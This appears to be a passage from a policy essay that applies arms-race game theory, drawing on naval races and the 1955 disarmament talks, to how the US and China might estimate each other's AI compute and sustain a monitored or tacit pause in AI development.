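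Argentina and Chile, the only pair on the list that includes no great power, raced from 1890 until they signed a naval treaty in 1902. Sondhaus mentions that in 1903 Britain bought two battleships that Chile had ordered from British yards and could not pay for. Expense was therefore probably part of why the race stopped, as it would be in Kydd's model of rivals who are unsure how long each can keep spending. It would be hard to attribute the end of the race to either side's rule for responding to the other's buildup.

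Other races on the list also ended through formal agreements. The race between Japan and the United States stopped in 1922 with the Washington treaty on battleships. Britain's naval rivalry with France and Russia lasted until 1904, when Britain and France settled their colonial disputes and had less reason to arm against each other. None of these is a clear case of two states stopping a race by matching each other's restraint.

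The Anglo-French race of 1840 to 1866 is the closest parallel to 1909. Downs and colleagues draw on the British politician Richard Cobden, who argued at the time that Britain's repeated panics about a French invasion had little basis. These panics did not lead to war with France, so a false alarm can evidently be expensive without being disastrous, at least for the richer side.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

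By May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. On 10 May the Soviet Union proposed reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons, but the talks failed. One simple explanation is that both governments wanted a treaty but mistrusted each other.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, rejects that explanation. Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The documents include records of National Security Council meetings and memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense, all from the government's debate over a disarmament plan by President Eisenhower's adviser Harold Stassen.

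Evangelista uses the 1955 case to criticize two theories. The first is tit-for-tat, which treats each state as a single player and overlooks groups inside it that want to keep arming. The second is GRIT, the psychologist Charles Osgood's proposal that a state should make a series of small concessions to gradually reduce its rival's mistrust. GRIT would have done little in 1955 if the main obstacle was a coalition in Washington that did not want the treaty.

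### Noise, preferences and politics at home

A false alarm is hard to recognise in figures for spending or ships. If A builds because it wrongly thinks B has built, the figures show A arming while B did not, as they would if A had armed to please its own shipyards. A regression on the naval programmes above would attribute most of the British jump in 1909 to something other than Germany. Historians can identify the false alarm only because they can compare the Admiralty's surviving estimates with what Germany built.

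Figures are better at showing that a state did not respond to its rival, as Germany did not when Britain changed its programme, but they cannot show why. Germany may have built steadily because its laws and politics set the pace, or because it was an aggressive state that would have built regardless of what Britain did. The two explanations overlap, since Tirpitz wanted a fleet that could challenge Britain and wrote the laws to protect that fleet from opponents at home. In 1955, too, the American preference for arming came partly from a struggle inside the government.

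Noise can also make an arms race look like deadlock. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, a mutual buildup 2, and restraint while the rival arms 1. A government that cannot detect cheating will prefer a mutual buildup to a disarmament treaty if it thinks the chance of being cheated is more than one half. Its documents will then show that it did not want the treaty, although it might have accepted one it could verify. To tell such a case from true deadlock, a historian needs evidence of what officials would have done with better inspections, and governments seldom record that.

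Rivals have even less evidence of each other's intentions than later researchers do. In 1982 American officials refused to declassify much of the defense secretary's June 1955 memorandum on Stassen's plan, including passages that Evangelista later quoted. They released the full text in 1989, 34 years after the Soviet government had to decide whether Washington wanted a treaty.

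## What rivals can see of each other's AI compute

In 1909 Britain judged German shipbuilding from nickel orders and from what one visitor could see across the ice. Today a government can estimate a rival's AI compute from commercial satellite photographs, company accounts and customs records. Many of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Governments can probably make somewhat better estimates, because their intelligence agencies can add secret sources to the same evidence. Compute is usually measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022.

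### Counting buildings from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then calculate how much heat these can remove to estimate how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

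Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model on those same figures, so the errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 26 per cent for one site. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch's first figure for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

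If these errors were independent, the total for 100 sites of equal size would have a standard error of less than 3 per cent. But Epoch applies the same assumptions about cooling and servers to many sites, and errors in those assumptions do not average out. Epoch also has not catalogued every site. In November 2026 it estimated that it covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent.

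Satellites can also show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. In June 2025, coloured streaks in an image showed that cooling fans on the first building were turning. In March 2026, another building had a crane over it and no vapour above its cooling towers, but by 12 May its fans were turning too. The images therefore date that building's start only to within almost ten weeks.

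Epoch estimated that by August 2026 the Horinger site had 81,000 H100e and could supply 170 MW to its computing equipment. Photographs do not show how many racks are empty, so Epoch used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

Power capacity is a poor guide to compute unless analysts know which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, at 946 MW. The Horinger site has 18 per cent of that capacity but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. An analyst who assumed that both sites used the same chips would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of about 2.6.

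Electricity records would help, but a rival's utilities are unlikely to share them, and many other customers, such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, also draw steady power day and night. Analysts can use infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to tell AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch is more confident about identifying the largest modern sites, but it notes that standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

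### Following the chips

Chip sales provide a check on the building counts. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and it reports its revenue every quarter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures contain errors too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that a bookkeeping mistake, corrected in April, had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent.

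Beijing can read all of this, as well as American building permits and the customs records behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Finding out who uses an American site is harder. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz 2025) describes a man who tried to buy a farm for an unnamed "Fortune 100 company" and wanted the owner to sign a non-disclosure agreement before he would give even limited details.

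Washington has a harder time estimating China's compute. Nvidia designed special versions of its chips for sale in China, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives more confident estimates for those than for older models that Nvidia sold worldwide. For Chinese production, David Feith, in a piece on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, but only about 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

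Analysts can also estimate the most chips Huawei could make, because they need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A similar upper limit on the number of Soviet missiles would have been useful to American analysts during the missile gap.

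#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. Indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal channels gave a median of about 530,000, and multiplying the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales gave about 700,000.

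To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch had to guess what share of chip smuggling is detected. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess is the largest source of uncertainty in the part of the estimate built from known cases, and it isn't based on evidence about chips.

Other analysts have reached similar totals, but not independently. Aqib Zakaria started from the Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024, and Epoch reused part of the Center's method. Their agreement could therefore hide a shared mistake, as it did among American agencies during the missile gap. Trade records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

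Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, but the published range for smuggling allows anything from 1.5 to 2.8 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore gives the estimate of China's total a standard error of about 19 per cent.

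### Official figures, leaks and spies

Official figures are hard to use without definitions. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI compute, about 17 per cent of the national total. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, but an H100 does twice as many calculations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. The national total is therefore about 820,000 H100e if the figure is for 8-bit calculations, or 1.65 million if it is for 16-bit. The higher number is closer to the total implied by Epoch's estimates, though official statistics may leave out smuggled chips.

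Analysts also have to check companies' claims and leaks against what the hardware can do. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* did this for a leaked transcript about the compute of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It also examined a claim by Meituan, another Chinese company, that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

Informants and hackers can learn things that satellites can't detect, such as which jobs a building's chips are running. Intelligence agencies don't publish error rates for these sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources to be less useful for small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

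China may have good access to American sites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also reports a claim that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version of the report it covers leaves out the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If the claim is right, a spy who gets close enough to count the chips may also learn how to shut them down. Coe and Vaynman expected states to refuse inspections for the same reason.

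### Detecting a hidden addition

Suppose a government's estimates of a rival's compute have normally distributed errors, and it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. It must then set its alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above the level it expects. If the standard error is 15 per cent, the threshold is almost 25 per cent above that level. The next table shows how often the government would catch a rival that had secretly added to its compute.

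| Standard error of the estimate | Estimate needed for an alarm | Chance of catching a 10% addition | Chance of catching a 25% addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% above expected | 64% | over 99% |
| 10% | 16% above expected | 26% | 80% |
| 15% | 25% above expected | 16% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% above expected | 13% | 35% |

Deterrence in the trigger model depends on the chance of an alarm. A 10 per cent addition raises that chance by 59 percentage points when the standard error is 5 per cent, but by only 11 when it is 15 per cent. With only the public evidence, Washington would be close to the bottom row and would detect a 10 per cent Chinese addition about one time in eight.

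Beijing can probably estimate America's total compute more accurately than Washington can estimate China's, but it also needs greater accuracy, because the United States has about seven times as much. A hidden 10 per cent addition to the American stock would equal roughly 70 per cent of China's, while a hidden 10 per cent addition to the Chinese stock would equal little more than 1 per cent of America's.

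If each check has a 16 per cent chance of catching the addition, a government needs four independent checks to have an even chance of catching it. If all four are based on the same wrong guess about smuggling, they are hardly better than one.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

An estimate of a rival's compute based on quarterly company accounts can easily be three months old. If the rival's compute doubles every six months, its true level is 41 per cent higher than the estimate, even if the estimate was exact for the date it covers (2^(3/6) ≈ 1.41).

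In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes a six-month doubling time in a model of an AI pause. Current data suggest slower growth. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate of seven months for total capacity since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of six to eight. In October 2026 Epoch found that the capacity sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match.

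| Age of an exact estimate | Excess if compute doubles every 6 months | Every 7 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41% | 35% | 26% |
| 6 months | 100% | 81% | 59% |
| 12 months | 300% | 228% | 152% |

Analysts can allow for growth by projecting old figures forward, but they need the right growth rate. If they assume that compute doubles every nine months and it actually doubles every six, a three-month projection will be 11 per cent too low. A mistake about growth can therefore be as large as the hidden addition in the previous example.

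A worldwide average may also be wrong for one country, because compute is added one building at a time. Epoch's estimate for Horinger was still 19,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 but had reached 81,000 by August.

### Finding a secret data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. A site that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. At 100 H100e, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

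If a state tries to hide its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They put a rough limit of around a million chips on the largest possible site by taking chip production and subtracting the chips that researchers have traced or probably could trace.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places to hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. An underwater site is technically feasible, but large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Technicians could work more easily in a disused mine. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be simpler still, since nobody would notice deliveries or staff. A secret site of this size would add only about 5 per cent to China's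 estimated stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, so Washington would be unlikely to notice it in the national total and would have to find the site itself.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before an agreement to slow AI development, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes the estimate in the discussion below the group's *Plan A*. The median is 1.5 million H100e, which is large because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world by 2029. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, so China might be able to hide more without an agreement. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

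These estimates are better evidence of how much a state could hide than of how soon anyone would find it. Huawei did not hide its Horinger site, where land clearing began 20 months before the first building was running. A secret site inside an existing factory would not give that warning. If each year's search had an independent one-in-four chance of success, such a site would have a 32 per cent chance of staying secret for four years.

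### What a perfect count would leave out

Even if a government knew about every chip its rival had, it would not know how the rival was using them. Gan's model divides a company's compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer, all on the same hardware. It assumes that a company working at full speed uses half its compute for capabilities research. Raising that share to 60 per cent would give the company a fifth more compute for this research without any new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute, but a company could change the division without any change visible to satellites.

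Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth as much research compute would make a rapid AI takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. It attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now. A rival government, which has less access to the companies' research, would find that pace even harder to judge.

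A country's usable compute also depends on software. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers who use Chinese chips must work with unstable and poorly documented software. Chip counts therefore probably overstate China's usable compute, which could grow as the software improves even if the count stayed the same.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries legally. It also doesn't show whether the use is commercial or military. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and an army could also use the chips that serve their customers.

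### Compared with missiles and warships

Missile silos are easier to interpret. Carnegie Corporation of New York published an account by a researcher who identified a Chinese silo field near Hami from commercial satellite images in 2021. A silo may be empty, but it has no civilian use. According to the same account, the researchers Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated in 2010 that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads, and the government then published the true number, 5,113. Warhead numbers were changing slowly by then, so a year-old count was still useful, whereas a year-old count of AI compute would be less than half the current level.

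A data centre is closer to a battleship in building time. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives building times of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites, and a German dreadnought took three years or slightly more. But a dreadnought's guns and armour took years to make and had to be ordered for that ship, whereas Epoch allows only about three months to fill a finished building at Horinger with servers. A state with chips in storage could openly put up several buildings, describe them as commercial, and decide later how quickly to fill them.

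Chips are also much easier to lose track of than ships. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites.

The greatest difficulty is that AI compute also has civilian uses. In 1909 Britain at least knew that German battleships were for war. Companies are building data centres quickly in both the United States and China, and would do so even if neither government wanted an advantage over the other. Suppose aggressive states expand their compute 95 per cent of the time and security-seeking states do so 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a government that sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive should raise that estimate to only 21 per cent after a perfectly accurate report of an expansion.

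## What the models imply for restraint in AI compute

A government that tries to respond to its rival's compute as it might respond to missiles must first decide what counts as a buildup. In the missile examples, two states settled on a number, such as 100 each, and treated anything above it as cheating. Compute has no such stable level because companies add to it every month, so a government can only compare its rival's compute with the amount it expected by that date.

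### Replying to compute that is always growing

The earlier results on matching also apply to AI compute if the errors are percentages of the true amount. If each side overstates the other's compute by 10 per cent, exact matching leaves both with nearly twice the compute they planned after seven rounds. If each matches only half of the other's apparent excess over plan, both settle about 10 per cent above plan.

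Thresholds carry over less well to AI compute, because a government can be wrong about normal growth as well as about the current level. Suppose it expects its rival's compute to double every nine months, but the rival's companies double it every seven. After a year the rival is 30 per cent above the expected level without hiding anything. With a standard error of 15 per cent and a threshold 25 per cent above the expected level, the government will probably raise a false alarm. Better counting makes a false alarm more likely. With a standard error of 5 per cent and a threshold 8 per cent above the expected level, the government is almost certain to raise one.

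The two sides could avoid forecasting growth by limiting the ratio between their stocks of compute. But Beijing is unlikely to accept the present ratio as permanent. Fearon's model of states holding out for better terms applies here even if nobody writes the terms down.

Civilian demand also makes it harder to threaten retaliation. In all the reply rules, a state punishes its rival by building more, but a government can't threaten to build faster if its companies already buy every chip they can get. It can make the threat only if it has been holding its companies back, which loses them business. An opening gesture is also hard to recognise, since construction may slow because a government wants to reassure its rival or because a company couldn't get enough electricity.

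### When there may be no later round

The reply rules also assume that a state cheated this year can respond next year. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state that cheats has some chance of winning the race for good. If it wins, it gets 4 every year. If it doesn't, it gets 4 once and 2 in each later year. Mutual restraint gives each state 3 a year.

| Chance that cheating wins for good | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
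|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | None |

When the chance that a breakout brings a permanent win is above one half, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state values a permanent win more. Nobody knows what that chance would be for AI. If it is high, a state can deter a rival's breakout only by being likely to catch it in time.

### Gan's model of a monitored pause

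Gan models this problem in a November 2026 working paper, in which two countries agree to stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. In the main example, it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and this help fades as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

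If the follower secretly resumes its research, monitoring uncovers it at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of no finding in a response window of w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of detection in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

Gan assumes the following payoffs, which are the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
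| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side catches it in time, because both then race, and 3.2 if not. Its average payoff is 1 + 2.2e^(−mw), so it complies if

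1 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w.

This deterrence bound requires only a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Deterrence works because the country prefers a certain payoff of 2.5 to the gamble of cheating.

Under the participation bound, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, because monitoring lowers each one's payoff by 27m and a pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race. Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

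The window shrinks during the pause even if neither country cheats, because both keep adding chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and makes the same progress in less time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
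|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. By month 24, its payoff is below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. Deterrence still holds at that point, but the game no longer applies because less time remains in the planned 36-month pause than the follower needs to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree at all. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research, the limit falls by eight months, to month 10.9.

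Countries can also extend the period in which cooperation can be sustained. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, a pause becomes safer and more valuable, and that period lasts until month 25.5. If the leader halves the flow of its discoveries to the follower, the time the follower initially needs to catch up rises from 12 months to 14.9.

#### Rivals that are nearly equal

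A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. If the two are also equal in capability, any advance puts the cheater ahead, so overtaking the rival cannot be what makes a breakout decisive. Gan instead assumes that a 12-month lead would be decisive, and finds that cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. If compute doubles every nine months instead of six, the same formula puts that limit at month 17.1.

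#### How much depends on the payoffs

These dates are not forecasts, and Gan describes the national payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative. The results are very sensitive to the danger of racing. The AI Futures Project scenario used for the rest of the model implies an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, twice the risk assumed in the game. At that level the leader would rather let a cheating follower advance than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, a pause brings so little benefit that cooperation ends almost at once.

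Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In the main example, a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the highest level of AI first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, a race is also an equilibrium.

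### The same pause without inspectors

Gan models a negotiated agreement in which both countries pay for monitoring and every finding is true and public. In a tacit pause, m is the rate at which each side's own intelligence would find a secret programme. The deterrence bound still applies, and it requires a 32 per cent chance of finding the programme in a year at the start of the pause, 41 per cent at month 12 and 55 per cent at month 24. If a year's search has a one-in-four chance of success, a tacit pause fails from the start. With an even chance, it could last until about month 20.

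The participation bound matters less for a tacit pause, because the two sides have no shared monitoring costs that either could refuse to pay. If a government already spends enough on intelligence for other reasons, a tacit pause could outlast a formal agreement that had become too expensive to monitor.

False alarms, which the model leaves out, make a tacit pause harder to sustain. Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding during the window that the other has cheated, and that either mistake starts a race. The pause then survives 64 per cent of the time, and its average value falls from 2.5 to 1.96. To deter cheating, the chance of catching a real cheater must rise from 32 to 45 per cent, because a country that complies can lose the pause through either side's mistake, while a cheating country loses nothing when its own analysts wrongly accuse the other side.

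The most serious difficulty is that the countries in Gan's model stop a kind of research, which satellites would do little to detect. An unwritten pause would therefore depend on spies and informants. Rivals could instead limit compute, which is easier to see because it requires data centres. A limit would also stop the window from shrinking, since a secret programme started in the second year would have no more chips than one started in the first. But it would restrict every commercial user of AI, and a country could still cheat by moving its existing chips from customers to research.

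### When accurate information makes a race more dangerous

Better intelligence makes a breakout easier to deter, but it can also make rivals more reckless if they race anyway. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that are developing a dangerous technology. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The winner uses the technology, which may cause a disaster that hurts both sides equally.

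The result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the model, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 20. States generally take more risks in decisive races, because cutting safety a little improves their chances a lot.

Suppose the state with the better performance always wins and both states know the gap in their capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level at the gap divided by η, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state minds its rival winning. If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If the gap is 0.09, the risk rises to 90 per cent, because with a rival so close behind, the leader could lose the race by being more careful.

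Openness therefore lowers the risk when rivals are far apart and raises it when they are close. On average it is safer than secrecy, except in very decisive races. In the paper's main numerical example, secrecy is safer when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of openness. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own programme low priority, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons secretly without setting off a race. The examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they do not test it.

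An accurate count of compute might reassure both governments if it showed that one was far ahead. It would be less reassuring if the follower could stay close with little compute, as Gan's follower does by copying. The model also assumes a race, so it explains how carefully states would compete but not whether they would agree to stop.

### Showing that a lead would not be used

A state may also fear what its rival would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI powerful enough to get its way against any rival indefinitely. Another country might start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could convince that country that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten its survival.

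In the signalling games, state A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but state B does not. A sends a costly signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. The outcome depends on when A bears the cost of the signal.

| Type of cost | When A pays | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A breaks its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from using the advantage |
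| Reducible | At once, but A recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sunk | At once, whatever A does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever A does | No |

Suppose an aggressive A would gain 10 by using its advantage. A penalty of 6 for breaking its promise still leaves it 4 better off, but a penalty of 10 removes the gain. A sunk cost of 10 does not change A's incentive to use its advantage, because A has already incurred it by the time it chooses. The sunk cost also does not show that A is restrained, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early attack and will accept at least as large a sunk cost as a restrained one.

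A believable signal may still fail if A's government could change. If B would lose 10 by being dominated and 2 by fighting now, B should wait only if the chance that A turns aggressive is 20 per cent or less.

These results concern the use of an AI advantage, and Patell and Guest explicitly set aside the option of not developing such AI. Restraint in building compute does not fit neatly into their table. A state that spends money on a goodwill project bears a sunk cost, but a state that leaves chips unbuilt also delays its own advantage. As in Kydd's model of reassurance, an aggressive state would find such a delay harder to imitate.

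Under one proposal in the paper, the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would be a reducible cost with no fixed deadline for recovering it, so the United States would not become free to attack once a deadline passed. It might still take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such limits today. They are more hopeful about weaker measures, because a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance.

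### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

Few of the best-known acts of restraint in 2026 count as tacit bargaining. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work that year while they improved their safeguards. A company that pauses to fix its own problem is not bargaining with its rivals, even if the pause influences them.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms in a similar position. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for another to give in.

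In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development of AI. Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This looks somewhat like an opening gesture and a matching reply, but both public promises concerned scrutiny, and neither company promised to use less compute. The evaluators could still make later restraint easier if rivals believe their reports.

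After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while China called it AI and said the exchange would take place in November.

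The statements set no limit on chips or data centres. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the summit also produced a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs. Each government therefore has something besides AI to offer the other, but a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the dialogue was under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings.

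In the models, a state often doesn't know what its rival thinks it has seen, and the incident channel could help with this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country might trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. The channel is for accidents and attacks, not estimates of compute that look suspicious. But if B could tell A that an intrusion was an accident, A would be less likely to treat it as the start of a breakout.

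### Can tacit restraint work?

The case for tacit restraint starts from a shared danger. A government that expects a race to end in disaster may prefer mutual restraint even to winning, which makes it a security seeker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a stable pause is possible under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure it would win by racing.

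Rivals may also be able to sustain a bargain without outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Each side keeps to the pact because it would lose something by leaving. Such a pact must be negotiated, but it then relies on the same incentives as tacit restraint. In Gan's model, though, some kinds of sharing could be dangerous, because a follower that learns from the leader's AI research catches up sooner.

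The difficulty of detection is a strong argument for the view that only a verified agreement can work. Outside intelligence may be good enough to detect very large new sites, but probably not a change in how existing chips are used. Inspectors could detect such a change, but only if the two sides can avoid the danger that Coe and Vaynman see in inspections.

A more pessimistic view is that even a verified agreement would fail. If either government values leadership more than it fears disaster, the two are in deadlock and better monitoring cannot help. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he still saw some value in talking about the risks. He thought the United States was ahead, but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A close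 race is especially dangerous in both Gan's model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

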